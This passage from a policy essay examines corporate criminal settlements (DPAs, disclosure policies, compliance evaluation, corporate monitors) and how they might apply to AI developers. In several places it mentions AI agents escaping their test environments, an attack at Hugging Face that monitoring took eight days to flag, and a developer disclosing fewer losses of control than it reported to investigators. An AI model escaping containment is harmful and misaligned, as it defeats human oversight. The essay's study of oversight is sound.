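Byars wants judges to check these agreements, but appeals courts have left them little power to do so. The Speedy Trial Act, the federal law that sets deadlines for criminal trials, allows prosecutors to defer a case "with the approval of the court". In 2015 a federal judge in Washington used that clause to reject a DPA with Fokker Services, a Dutch aerospace company accused of breaking US sanctions, because he thought the terms too lenient. The appeals court reversed him the next year, holding that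 charging decisions belong to prosecutors and that a judge cannot refuse an agreement merely because its terms seem inadequate. Other appeals courts have followed that decision, and bills in Congress to require real review have failed.

In England and Wales, a judge considers whether an agreement is fair and in the interests of justice, first at a private hearing during negotiations and again after prosecutors and the company have agreed on the terms. The judge gives reasons for the final approval in public. The law requires a penalty broadly comparable to the fine a court would have imposed after a guilty plea. A judge also decides whether the company has broken the agreement, whereas in the United States prosecutors decide this themselves.

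Despite having these powers, British judges approved all twelve agreements that the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, reached between 2015 and 2021. In 2017 they accepted a 50% discount for the engine maker Rolls-Royce, which had not reported its own bribery but had cooperated unusually fully. This supports Byars's argument that judges tend to approve anything if the test is as broad as "the interests of justice". He proposes requiring them instead to find specifically that the admitted facts establish every element of the crime, that the penalty follows the guidelines, and that any reforms address the misconduct without interfering unduly with the business.

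The approval rate may understate the effect of British review, because prosecutors who expect a judge's questions may not propose an agreement they would struggle to defend. Judges also publish their reasons, so other companies can learn what earned a discount. That would help AI developers, who have no past cases to learn from. However, Britain would have to change the law to use a DPA for an incident like the one at Hugging Face, because the list of eligible crimes that Parliament enacted in 2013 covers fraud, bribery and other economic offenses but not computer hacking.

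### Whether rewarding disclosure works

It is too early to know how the 2026 policy has affected companies' decisions to report, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered a similar bargain since 1995. Under its audit policy, a company that discovers a violation through systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it can avoid all of the part of the civil penalty based on the violation's seriousness. If the company found the violation another way, that part is reduced by 75%. The EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rules. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm do not qualify.

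In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel tested what prompts companies to use the policy. They combined the EPA's disclosure records with data on inspections and other enforcement to see which facilities reported violations. Facilities were more likely to report if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Companies thus responded both to the reward and to the sense that regulators were watching them.

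A company might disclose a minor violation only to appear cooperative. To see whether disclosure meant more than that, Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) compared what happened at facilities after they disclosed violations with what happened at similar facilities that had not disclosed. Regulators later inspected the disclosing facilities less often, and this appears to have been justified, because those facilities improved their compliance and environmental performance. The environmental improvement is the stronger evidence, since fewer inspections can lead to fewer recorded violations. But it may partly be a selection effect, because managers who had already decided to clean up a plant may have been more willing to report its past violations.

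In another study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel asked when a promise to self-police leads to real changes. They followed industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to keep their promises if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and if they had made the promise without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor records were much less likely to follow through. These findings are discouraging for DPAs, because companies sign them under direct threat of prosecution and often have poor records. They suggest prosecutors should rely less on these companies' promises and more on outside checks.

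The audit policy also attracted mostly minor disclosures. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared the violations that companies disclosed with those that the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. The disclosed violations more often concerned paperwork and reporting, and less often emissions. Companies may have withheld their worst violations, or their audits may have been better at finding paperwork problems than emissions. An AI developer could similarly disclose that it filed an incident report late while saying nothing about a model that got out of its test environment.

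The EPA's bargain seems to have worked in large part because of inspections. Federal prosecutors have no inspectors who routinely visit companies and mostly learn of offenses from whistleblowers, other agencies, the press and the companies themselves. AI developers face almost no outside inspection, so a leniency policy for them would probably produce more disclosures if the government could also find incidents itself, for example through the resident evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI Act.

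### Whether prosecutors should design the reforms

If a company reports an offense and prosecutors decline to charge it, the company largely chooses its own reforms, although prosecutors must be satisfied with them. Under a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), prosecutors can dictate the reforms. Arlen and Kahan would let them do so only at companies whose managers gain from weak controls, and would rely on fines and general rules elsewhere.

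They reason that a crime does not prove that a company's leaders are unwilling to prevent crime, since even a well-run company will have some dishonest employees. If the company's controls were weak because the expected fine was too low to justify better ones, other companies in the same position probably have weak controls too, and a DPA binds only the one that was caught. A DPA also relies on prosecutors to judge which controls are worth their cost, although the company usually knows more about this and has good reason to choose well if it faces an adequate fine.

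Some prosecutors have also used their power for purposes that had little to do with the crime. In a 2005 DPA over accounting fraud, the drug maker Bristol-Myers Squibb agreed to endow an ethics chair at Seton Hall University's law school. Chris Christie, the US attorney in charge of the case, had studied there.

Supporters of imposed reforms, as Haugh and McCartney summarize their argument, reply that an agreement can change a company's culture without harming employees and shareholders as a conviction would. Prosecutors may also have spent years studying how a particular company's controls failed, so they know things that the writers of a general rule don't. Arlen and Kahan's test is also hard to apply, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether managers tolerated weak controls for their own benefit or made a mistake.

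Arlen and Kahan's argument depends on fines being high enough, which may be impossible for an AI developer that could cause more harm than it can pay for. There are also still few general rules on how developers must contain and test their models. It is therefore easier to justify imposing reforms on an AI developer than on a company that pays bribes, at least until such rules exist. But the objection that prosecutors lack expertise is also stronger for AI developers, since few prosecutors could design a secure environment for testing AI agents. Prosecutors could reduce that problem by requiring results, such as passing an independent containment test, and leaving the engineering to the developer.

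The 2026 policy limits imposed reforms differently, by sparing companies that report their offenses, whether or not their managers had reason to tolerate those offenses. A company whose executives took part in a crime can therefore escape outside supervision, although Arlen and Kahan would consider this kind of company the most likely to need it. Its report is some reassurance, because someone at the company was willing to expose its leaders. But if those executives remain in charge, they will also run the reforms.

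## How to tell a working compliance program from a paper one

A prosecutor can easily see a compliance program's rules, training records and staff size, but has much more difficulty seeing whether the program prevents crime, because an offense that never happened produces no evidence. A company that wants credit can therefore spend its money on what prosecutors see. The most reliable evidence of whether a program works comes from testing parts of it and from decisions that cost the company money.

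### Why a clean record proves little

In the scanner maker's example, judging a program by the company's record would mislead prosecutors. The real program made bribes easier to discover, so the chance of a known bribe was 5% a year, compared with 2% under the paper program. Over ten years, a company with the paper program would have an 82% chance of keeping a clean record, while one with the real program would have a 60% chance. If the two kinds of company were equally common, 58% of those with clean records would have paper programs.

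A known offense can mean either that a compliance program failed to prevent misconduct or that it worked well enough to detect it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024), like the Department's December 2026 guidance on AI, gives a program credit if it found the offense.

### The Justice Department's three questions

Prosecutors examine a compliance program mainly through the questions in the Justice Department's September 2024 guidance. Jestin, Bitkower and colleagues (2024), in *Key Insights from DOJ's September 2024 Update*, count this as the fifth version. Its questions fall under three headings: whether the program is well designed, whether it has the resources and authority to function, and whether it works in practice. The Department says they are neither a checklist nor a formula, so a company cannot work out its credit in advance.

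To judge the design, prosecutors first ask how the company identified its risks and whether it concentrates on the largest ones. A company that reviews every client dinner but rarely looks at payments to foreign consultants would do badly. Prosecutors also ask whether the company tested what employees learned in training, and whether it changed its rules after its own incidents or those of similar companies. At the scanner maker, they would ask why the company needed the consultant, whether the contract described the work, and whether anyone checked that the consultant had done it.

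Under the second heading, prosecutors compare the pay, rank and turnover of compliance staff with those of other departments, and the company's technology for detecting crime with its technology for finding customers. They ask whether compliance staff can get the data they need, whether senior managers sit in on their meetings with directors, and why the company has turned down their requests for money. They also look for deals that the company stopped or changed because compliance staff objected, and for bonuses it withheld or took back. A recovered bonus is harder to fake than a policy on recovering bonuses, because an executive has to give up the money.

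To find out whether a program works in practice, prosecutors ask whether earlier audits or complaints gave the company a chance to catch the offense, and if so, why it missed them. The U.S. Department of Justice says that one of the hardest questions prosecutors face is whether the program was working at the time of the offense. If the scanner maker starts checking consultants' invoices after its bribe comes to light, it has shown that it can respond to an investigation, but its earlier program may still have been worthless.

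The September 2024 version added questions about AI, mostly for companies that use it. Prosecutors ask whether the company has assessed how the technology could lead it to break the law, whether controls keep the technology to its intended purposes, and what standard of human decision-making the company judges it against. They also ask how the company limits deliberate or reckless misuse by insiders, and how quickly it can detect and correct AI decisions that conflict with the company's values.

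That last question works well for AI developers because the answer is a length of time. OpenAI says its monitoring took eight days to raise an alert about the Hugging Face attack. The Department does not specify what delay is acceptable, so prosecutors would have to decide whether eight days was reasonable.

### Why credit may reward cosmetic programs

A company can answer many of the other questions with documents. Krawiec, in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), argued that this problem undermines the whole idea of compliance credit. The law is based on the assumption that compliance programs reduce misconduct, but she found little evidence that they do. The outward signs of an effective program are easy to copy, and courts and regulators struggle to judge whether a program works, especially after an offense. A company that profits from breaking the law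 can therefore copy the signs, continue as before and pay less when it is caught. Its program may also reassure investors and customers who would otherwise have avoided the company.

Krawiec expected honest companies to suffer too, by buying compliance structures they may not need. Even a company with sincere managers and sensible incentives will eventually employ someone who commits a crime. It will then look careless if its competitors have thick manuals and large compliance departments and it doesn't. The main beneficiaries are the lawyers and consultants who sell these structures. They also help decide what counts as "effective", because legislators leave the term vague and the people with the most at stake fill in the details.

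Her argument depends on how often evaluators mistake a paper program for a real one. In the scanner maker's example, the paper program was cheaper only if evaluators made that mistake more than 37.5% of the time. Nobody seems to have measured the rate for prosecutors. Krawiec accepted that most managers probably want to prevent violations. Weak evidence that programs work is also different from evidence that they fail. She was most clearly right about evaluators who check only whether a policy exists, as research on employment discrimination cases suggests many judges did.

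### How judges came to accept formal structures

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbade discrimination at work but left employers unsure how to comply. They responded with antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures and formal performance reviews, which spread until most people regarded them as normal good practice. Employers' lawyers then cited them in court. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, call this "legal endogeneity", meaning that companies shape the standard by which courts later judge them. In a random sample of 1,024 federal opinions from 1965 to 1999, they found that judges increasingly inferred from the mere presence of such structures that an employer had not discriminated.

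Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, used the same opinions to study which side won. They counted a judge as deferring to a structure if the judge treated it as evidence for the employer without examining whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it didn't. In district courts, the share of opinions with such deference rose from 20–30% in the 1970s and 1980s to over 35% by 1999. In appeals courts, it rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s.

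*Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000) shows how weak a policy a judge could accept. The employer's harassment policy required the employee to complain first to her immediate supervisor, who was the man she accused, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The judge acknowledged these flaws but wrote that "any reasonable policy will do" and ruled for the employer.

Krieger and colleagues' estimates imply that each structure a judge accepted without scrutiny cut the odds of the employee winning anything by about 67%, while each structure the judge examined and found adequate cut them by about 70%. An unexamined structure therefore helped the employer in court almost as much as one the judge had examined and approved. Judges also accepted nearly twice as many structures without scrutiny as they examined and approved.

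Some judges may have decided for the employer on other grounds and cited its policies afterwards. Krieger and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole pattern. The effect was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favor employees, and it held in a type of ruling where judges may not draw inferences against the employee. Prosecutors have advantages these judges lacked, including subpoenas and a long list of questions, but they too are often short of time and unfamiliar with the industry.

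The same could happen with AI safety frameworks. If most frameworks come to include, say, a table of dangerous capabilities and an advisory committee, courts may start to treat them as proof of safety.

### Testing hotlines by using them

Evaluators can avoid this trap by trying out a structure instead of reading about it. Soltes (2018), in *The Difficulty of Being Good*, did this for the hotlines through which employees report misconduct. He drew a random sample of 250 large and midsize American public companies, called their hotlines and followed the links to their reporting websites. Where a company took reports online or by email, he also sent it up to four invented inquiries over two months:

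- A city council member wants to use the company's parking lot for his child's school, and may later vote on zoning that affects the company.
- Someone is holding back invoices, which may distort the accounts.
- A photograph shows a co-worker at a neo-Nazi rally.
- A manager gives a client's account to employees who drink with the client, which disadvantages a colleague who does not drink for religious reasons.

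Each inquiry asked for advice, so that the company had a reason to reply.

Soltes was able to test the hotlines of 231 companies and found at least one obstacle to reporting at 49 of them (21%). Web pages did not load, emails bounced and phone lines were dead. One "anonymous" hotline accepted emails only from identifiable company accounts. At another company, the employee who answered told him he had the wrong number, then used caller ID to call him back and offer to take his anonymous report. Sixteen of the 53 obstacles he found effectively blocked the reporting channel. Nearly all of these companies' codes of conduct listed a hotline, so a prosecutor who read only the codes would not have discovered the obstacles.

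Companies did better once an inquiry got through. They left only 10% of 638 inquiries unanswered, and the average reply took less than five days. This is evidence against the harsher claim that most hotlines exist only for show. Soltes suspects that many of the faulty hotlines once worked but nobody maintained them. But not every reply was careful. Forty-six companies gave a definite answer about the parking lot without asking for more information, and they split almost evenly between allowing it and forbidding it.

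The results also show that it is risky to judge a hotline by a company's general reputation. Companies that a standard statistical model rated as having stronger financial controls were more likely to have a broken reporting channel. Soltes suggests that their hotlines may get less use, which would let faults go unnoticed.

His test ended with the company's reply, but a company can reply politely to a report and then do nothing. Soltes quotes an audit manager at ADT, a home security company, who wrote that ADT received more than 100 fraud allegations a year but that nobody investigated them adequately before 2014. More than seven calls over two years had pointed to one theft scheme, which cost the company over $100,000. A proper investigation of the first call might have limited the loss to $7,000. To catch this kind of failure, an evaluator has to follow a report through to its outcome,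 and prosecutors' guidance now includes the question of whether companies do this themselves.

Soltes proposes that FBI agents call a company's hotline before prosecutors bring charges. Prosecutors have usually relied on the company for evidence about its own program, after it has had time to fix the program. A few calls would cost almost nothing and would show how well the hotline works before the company's lawyers start preparing it for inspection.

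### When planning duties change conduct

Companies sometimes change their conduct even when the law only requires them to plan. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the theory behind this approach, which they called management-based regulation, in a 2003 article. The regulator requires each company to study its own risks and write its own plan to reduce them, instead of telling it which technology to use or limiting the harm it may cause. Coglianese and Lazer argued that this works best where companies differ too much for one technology to suit them all, and where the regulator cannot easily measure the harm.

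*Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) gives the example of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own safety program. Managers must assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency plan, train their employees and inform the surrounding community, but the program does not prescribe a particular technology or level of safety. California's SB 53 is similar in that each AI developer writes the framework it must follow.

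The best evidence comes from rules on toxic chemicals. In the early 1990s, 14 states began requiring manufacturing plants to review their production processes and set goals and procedures for reducing toxic risks. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear 2007) compared about 31,000 plants in states with and without these rules. Plants subject to the rules reduced their releases by roughly 30% more than the others and were more likely to change their processes to create less waste. The effect lasted about six years, perhaps because plants had made the cheapest improvements by then. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* also found that state and federal pollution prevention programs affected toxic releases.

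But plants report their own releases, so some of the reported improvement may not have been real. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower the reported figures, depending on whether regulators can verify them. Coglianese and Lazer recommended planning duties for harms that are hard to measure, but the strongest evidence that such duties work comes from a harm that every large plant had to report in pounds each year.

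Employment research suggests that measurement matters. Krieger and colleagues cite a study by Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, which found that employers appointed more women and minorities as managers when the government held them accountable for hiring and promotion targets. Diversity training and diversity evaluations achieved little.

A requirement to write a safety framework is therefore more likely to change what an AI developer does if the developer must also report something countable, such as how often its agents escape their test environment, and someone checks the count. OpenAI, for example, had publicly disclosed far fewer losses of control than it acknowledged to California's investigators.

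### Signals that misled at Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo had a code of ethics, training on sales practices, a hotline and an internal audit department. In September 2016 it agreed to pay $185 million to settle claims that employees under pressure to meet sales goals had opened as many as two million accounts without customers' permission.

It had also fired about 5,300 employees for improper sales practices over roughly five years. This looked like strict enforcement, and senior managers took it as a sign that their controls were catching a few dishonest people. In 2017, an investigation by the bank's independent directors found that the sales goals had driven the misconduct. The internal auditors had generally rated the controls effective but had not tried to find out why so many employees were breaking the rules.

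The complaints were just as easy to misread. In 2017, the bank's federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, reviewed its own supervision. It found that when its examiners asked about 700 whistleblower complaints in January 2010, the head of the retail bank told them the number reflected a culture that encouraged people to speak up. The examiners did not press her for an analysis of the cause. Soltes writes, citing the directors' investigation, that the bank's officers did not follow up on numerous hotline reports of fraudulent accounts.

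Dismissals and complaints rise both when a program works well and when misconduct is widespread. A better test would have been whether, after the complaints, the bank lowered its sales goals or disciplined the managers who set them. Under their guidance, prosecutors now consider whether a company has checked that employees can meet its commercial targets without breaking the rules. At an AI developer, the equivalent question would be whether staff have time to finish the promised safety tests before the planned release date.

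### Measures that are hard to fake

A determined company can manipulate any measure, but these would be hard to manipulate because the company would have to do much of the real work, give up money or persuade many employees to lie.

- Planted reports and alerts. An evaluator sends a report through the hotline and follows it until someone acts. At an AI developer, the evaluator could stage an agent's escape from a sandbox and time how long staff take to stop the run.
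- Repeated checks on a random sample. The evaluator chooses past payments or safety tests and looks for evidence that the company reviewed them properly. If the company had skipped a tenth of its reviews, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time.
- Costly decisions, such as refused deals, delayed releases and bonuses taken back from executives. The records should date from before the investigation began.
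- The time from the first warning to effective action, which the evaluator works out from original logs and messages instead of the company's summary.
- The share of serious incidents that the company found before outsiders did. The evaluator should define "serious" in advance, so that the company cannot improve its score by counting trivial finds.
- Confidential interviews with employees whom the evaluator selects, including people who have left the compliance or safety team.

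## What companies did after settling

Companies that settle criminal cases often spend heavily on compliance afterwards, but it is unclear whether those with a DPA or an NPA go on to offend less than those that plead guilty. The clearest finding is that recorded violations fell by about a fifth while a corporate monitor was at the company, but there was no clear reduction after the monitor left. Since 2025 the Department of Justice has made monitors harder to impose.

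### What settlements changed inside companies

*Out of Site, Out of Mind?* (Gallo, Lynch and Tomy, 2023) covers 193 DPAs and NPAs that the Department signed with publicly listed companies from 2001 to 2019. Of these, 82% required the company to set up or improve a compliance program, and 51% required changes to its board. Such reforms can cost far more than the penalty. *Crime and Punishment* (Shirley, 2023) gives the example of Walmart, which agreed to pay $137 million in a 2019 NPA over violations of the foreign bribery law. Walmart estimated that its internal investigations and compliance improvements had cost more than $900 million.

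Executives seem to have lost less than shareholders. Shirley cites a study by Brandon Garrett, Nan Li and Shivaram Rajgopal, which found that chief executives of prosecuted companies were more likely to leave in the year of the prosecution. It found no evidence that they took pay cuts. A chief executive who expects to keep their job and salary has little personal reason to care about the terms of a settlement.

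Avoiding a conviction is supposed to protect employees and shareholders who had no part in the crime. De Franco, Small and Wahid (2019), in *The Effect of Deferred Prosecution Agreements on Firm Performance*, found little sign of this when they compared 109 companies that had signed DPAs or NPAs with 496 that the government had prosecuted. After three years, the companies with agreements had stock returns 21.4 percentage points lower than the prosecuted companies. Their growth in sales was also 11.2 points lower, and their growth in number of employees was 11.0 points lower.

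These preliminary results don't prove that the agreements caused the decline. A company that had won orders with bribes would lose sales if it stopped paying them, so part of the decline could reflect reform. But the results don't support the belief, common since Arthur Andersen's collapse, that a DPA protects a company's workforce.

### Whether companies offended again

Shirley began with 212 settlements by US public companies between 2001 and 2018, of which 127 were DPAs or NPAs and 85 were guilty pleas. The tests cover 2003 to 2018 and use each company's first settlement. They measure how a company's record changed after it settled, and whether the change differed for companies that pleaded guilty. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the chance that a company had each kind of problem in a given year.

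| Problem | All crimes: DPA or NPA | All crimes: guilty plea | Financial crimes only: DPA or NPA | Financial crimes only: guilty plea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime that federal prosecutors later punished | −14 | +2 | −18 | −21 |
| Accounting misconduct punished by the SEC | −8 | 0 | −10 | +8 |
| Violation punished by a regulator | +7 | 0 | +9 | +15 |
| Serious correction to published accounts | +3 | +6 | +8 | +10 |

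Shirley concludes that DPAs and NPAs can deter major misconduct but do not necessarily reduce regulatory violations. The evidence from comparing them with guilty pleas is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Across all crimes, the agreements and guilty pleas differed clearly only in repeat prosecutions, where chance alone would produce a gap that large about 4% of the time. For accounting cases and regulatory violations, the figure was about 12%, too high to rule out chance.

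The advantage in repeat prosecutions also disappears when only financial crimes, such as bribery and fraud, are compared. Only 18 of the 111 financial cases ended in a guilty plea, so the estimate for guilty pleas is very imprecise. In these cases, regulatory violations became more common after both kinds of settlement, and increased more after guilty pleas. The clearest result in favor of agreements is that companies that signed them over financial crimes were less likely to commit new accounting misconduct. They also had fewer weaknesses in their internal controls than companies that pleaded guilty.

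The study's measure of repeat crime may favor DPAs and NPAs. It counts each year in which a company committed a crime that prosecutors later punished, and this appears to include the original offense. If so, a company that paid bribes for seven years before signing a DPA would show a much larger improvement than one that pleaded guilty to a single oil spill, even if neither offended again. Prosecutors used DPAs or NPAs in 38 of the 43 foreign bribery cases, while 30 of the 34 environmental cases ended in guilty pleas.

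The follow-up is also short. Shirley used settlement data from February 2019 and estimates that punishment usually comes two to four years after misconduct ends, so the data would omit many crimes committed from 2016 on.

If the reforms in these agreements reduced crime, companies with stricter terms should have been prosecuted again less often. Shirley tested this for the 88 agreements that required a compliance program, the 19 that required a compliance overseer and the 36 that required a monitor. None of these terms had a clear additional effect on repeat prosecutions. The groups are small, so the tests could have missed a modest benefit.

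Critics of the agreements often rely on simple counts. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen's 2019 report, *Soft on Corporate Crime*, identified 38 repeat offenders in a review of 535 agreements. Prosecutors had declared a breach only seven times, though they later declared Boeing in breach too. Public Citizen's *During Biden’s Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell* reported that 15% of agreements with large corporations involved repeat offenders. These counts show that some companies offend again after receiving leniency, but not that the same companies would have behaved better after a conviction.

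### Why the results are hard to interpret

Companies that receive DPAs and NPAs differ from those that plead guilty. In Shirley's data, they had average assets of about $75 billion, compared with $28 billion for companies that pleaded guilty. Larger companies have more employees who might break the law and more regulators watching them, which could make the agreements look worse than they are. But prosecutors also favor companies that report their offenses and cooperate, and the leaders of those companies may already have decided to reform, which could make the agreements look better than they are. Shirley compares each company with its own past, which accounts for lasting differences such as size, but not for a decision to reform made at about the time of the settlement.

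The results also depend on what counts as a repeat offense, and an advocate could accurately quote any of three figures. In Shirley's original sample, 22 companies, or about 12%, settled more than once, including JPMorgan, which settled four times. Their second and later settlements make up 13% of all settlements. Counting their first ones too raises the share to 24%.

A broader definition makes almost every large company a repeat offender. Gallo and colleagues counted penalties from 47 federal agencies, including small workplace safety fines, and found that the median company in their sample had 20 violations over two decades. A narrow legal definition can miss repeat offenders. *Recidivist Organizational Offenders and the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2025) points out that DPAs and NPAs let companies resolve charges without a conviction. The sentencing guidelines add points for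 similar past misconduct only if a court or an agency has ruled on it, so a company could sign several agreements and still look like a first offender at sentencing.

Researchers can also count only the offenses that someone discovers. If a DPA made a company like the scanner maker start monitoring, its staff might commit fewer offenses while the number of known offenses rose, and a researcher might conclude that the agreement had failed.

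Prosecutors' choices also affect the count. Shirley found more repeat prosecutions among companies that had signed agreements with federal prosecutors in Manhattan, and suggests that this office may be more aggressive. Prosecutors in other offices may hesitate to charge a company that is still under an agreement, because a new charge would suggest that their settlement had failed. Regulators don't have that reason to hold back, which could help explain why Shirley found fewer new prosecutions but more regulatory violations after DPAs and NPAs.

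The evidence therefore does not show that either kind of settlement produces better behavior. Similar studies of AI developers would be even harder to interpret, because few officials inspect those companies. If a developer reported fewer incidents after a settlement, only an independent count could show whether its models were better contained or its staff had stopped looking for incidents.

### How prosecutors choose monitors

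A corporate monitor checks a company's reforms, studies how its controls failed, and recommends changes. The company can't dismiss the monitor at will, as it could an ordinary consultant. The monitor under Bristol-Myers Squibb's 2005 DPA could require any step he believed necessary to comply with the agreement. Gallo and colleagues write that he reported to prosecutors every quarter, and that senior managers could read his reports only after prosecutors reviewed them. He uncovered antitrust violations unrelated to the original case. The company dismissed its chief executive and later pleaded guilty to making false statements to the government.

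The early process for appointing monitors allowed favoritism. In 2007 Chris Christie, the US attorney in that case, chose John Ashcroft's consulting firm to monitor the medical device maker Zimmer. Christie had served under Ashcroft when Ashcroft was attorney general. Zimmer expected to pay the firm between $28 million and $52 million. After an outcry, the Department issued its first general rules on choosing monitors in March 2008.

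Under the Criminal Division's procedure, the company normally proposes three candidates for monitor and names its preference. Prosecutors interview them, a committee reviews the choice, and the deputy attorney general's office must approve it. Candidates must have no ties to the company that could compromise their independence. These steps make it harder for one prosecutor to reward a friend, although a candidate still needs a company's nomination to be considered and may hope for more such work.

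Gallo and colleagues found that 59 of the 193 agreements they studied required a monitor, and 27 of those 59 concerned foreign bribery. Companies that had disclosed their own wrongdoing were about 20 percentage points less likely to be given a monitor, after allowing for other differences. Monitors were more common when the company paid a large penalty, had to change its board or had fewer independent directors. Prosecutors therefore seem to have imposed monitors mainly on companies they trusted less.

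The average monitor stayed for 31 months and had to write roughly four reports. Of the 57 whom Gallo and colleagues could identify, 86% had law degrees, 72% were former prosecutors and a quarter had been monitors before. They could hire accountants and compliance consultants to help. At an AI developer, a former prosecutor could check whether managers had acted on staff warnings, but would need security engineers to judge whether a test environment could contain an AI agent.

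### Violations during and after a monitor's stay

To see whether monitors reduced misconduct, Gallo and colleagues used Violation Tracker, a database of corporate penalties run by the nonprofit Good Jobs First. Companies in their sample had 8,820 violations from 2000 to 2019, of which 37% were employment cases and 25% were environmental cases. They compared the change in violations at companies with monitors to the change at companies that had signed agreements without monitors.

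While monitors were in place, their companies had 18% to 25% fewer violations relative to companies without monitors. Part of this gap arose because violations at companies without monitors rose by about 12% in the basic model, though that increase was too uncertain to distinguish from no change. After the monitors left, violations at their former companies were 3% to 10% lower than at the others, also too small a difference to distinguish from none. The results are consistent with a complete return to earlier levels, but they can't rule out a small lasting improvement.

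Gallo and colleagues calculate that a reduction of 18% to 25% means 8 to 12 fewer violations per company. They apply those percentages to the 46 violations that the average company had over twenty years, but a typical monitor stayed for less than three years. An average company would have had about six violations in that time, so the reduction would prevent only one or two.

The benefit could still be large if the prevented violation was serious. A simple count gives a foreign bribery scheme the same weight as a missing safety rail, and monitors concentrate on the kind of crime that led to the settlement. However, Gallo and colleagues found no evidence that the average penalty per violation after monitors left was lower than at other companies.

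They then looked for a change in corporate culture by analyzing how executives answered questions on calls with investors. They used a language model trained to find words related to ethics and compliance, and found that executives at monitored companies used such words about a quarter more while the monitor was there. They report that this improvement did not last, although their estimates for the period after the monitor left are slightly higher, but too uncertain to show a lasting change. Word use is a weak measure of culture, since executives may talk about compliance simply because an investor has asked about the monitor.

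Changes in what executives said tended to last longer when the monitor had done the job before or stayed for more time. Gallo and colleagues found no similar difference in violations, but their sample of 59 monitors may have been too small to detect one.

### Whether the monitors caused the decline

Companies with monitors had committed more serious offenses and accepted stricter terms than the others, so something other than the monitor might have reduced their violations. Gallo and colleagues tested this in several ways:

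- They checked the years before the agreements and found no significant difference in violations between the two groups.
- They matched companies on size, penalty, independent directors, voluntary disclosure and required board changes. The reduction was then 23% to 25%.
- They gave more weight to the unmonitored companies that most resembled the monitored ones. The reduction was then 25% to 32%.
- They matched agreements whose compliance requirements used similar wording. The reduction was about 18%, with weaker statistical support.
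- They calculated that hidden differences between the companies would have to matter at least twice as much as the measured ones to explain the result.

Prosecutors used monitors more under some administrations than others, so whether a company got one depended partly on when it settled. Together with the earlier checks, this makes it unlikely that the measured differences between companies explain the whole decline. But the checks can't rule out that a company expecting a monitor also replaced the managers who had caused its problems.

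Regulators might also have scrutinized a company less if it already had a monitor. Gallo and colleagues found no statistically significant change in EPA inspections, but a substantial drop is still possible. Among companies that the EPA inspected at all, they estimate that inspections fell by about 23% while the monitor was there, nearly as much as violations did, and this estimate is just short of statistical significance. They did not run the same test for workplace inspections, although employment cases were the largest group of violations.

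Shirley notes another problem, which is that Violation Tracker does not identify the year in which the misconduct happened. A fine that a company paid during a monitor's second year might be for something it did before the monitor arrived, and a fine it paid after the monitor left might be for something it did while the monitor was there. Delays matter less for workplace safety citations, which usually come within months, than for fraud cases, which can take years.

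One possible error would understate the monitors' effect. A monitor who searches a company's records should uncover more misconduct, as happened at Bristol-Myers Squibb, so if recorded violations fell, actual misconduct may have fallen further. On balance, monitors probably reduced violations while they were present, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

### What monitors cost

Companies seldom publish what they pay for monitors. Gallo and colleagues estimate from press reports and conversations with lawyers that a monitor and supporting team cost $30 million to $50 million in total, though one reportedly cost $130 million. The monitor alone may charge $1,500 to $2,000 an hour. The estimated total is about 2% of the average monitored company's yearly net income. Spread over 31 months, it is less than 1% of net income for that period, so the fees alone would rarely ruin a large business.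 But if each monitor prevented only one or two recorded violations, preventing each one cost tens of millions of dollars.

Monitored companies may also have become less inventive. After the monitor left, they applied for fewer patents than the comparison companies. Gallo and colleagues describe the gap as 43 patents, but their estimate appears to correspond to 43%. The estimated market value of the new patents was 56% lower. The monitored companies also spent less on research while the monitor was there. All three results have weak statistical support, and the companies may have cut research for other reasons, such as the larger penalties they had paid.

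If the effect is real, managers may have become more cautious, or compliance may have taken money and attention away from research. For an AI developer, some of that caution might be desirable, since the research can be dangerous. But a developer that feared falling behind its competitors would fight harder to avoid a monitor or to end the arrangement early.

Having a monitor can also benefit a company. In a working paper cited by Shirley, Rebecca Files, Gerald Martin and Yun Sun found that monitored companies paid lower audit fees and that their financial reports became more credible. An AI developer whose customers worried about safety might likewise find an independent report useful, if it could publish one. But most monitors' reports remain secret, partly to protect companies' business information, so outsiders can't learn what problems the monitor found or whether the company fixed them.

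### The retreat from monitors since 2025

Policy on monitors has changed with almost every administration. Gallo and colleagues report that about a third of agreements under President Obama required one. In 2018, under President Trump, the Department told prosecutors that many settlements would not need a monitor. In 2021 and 2022, under President Biden, it reversed much of that advice and called monitors an effective way to reduce repeat misconduct.

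On May 12, 2025, the Criminal Division narrowed its use of monitors again. Its head, Matthew Galeotti, told prosecutors to impose one only where the expected benefits outweigh the cost and the burden on the business. They must consider how likely the company is to commit another crime that seriously affects US interests, whether a regulator already supervises it, and how well its compliance program and controls work. If prosecutors appoint a monitor, they must cap hourly rates, approve a budget and meet regularly with the monitor and the company.

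These cost limits address a real problem, because monitors who bill by the hour have a reason to expand their work. The rule about other regulators makes sense for a bank, which bank examiners already supervise. It would rarely excuse an AI developer, because no federal agency yet supervises how developers contain and test their models.

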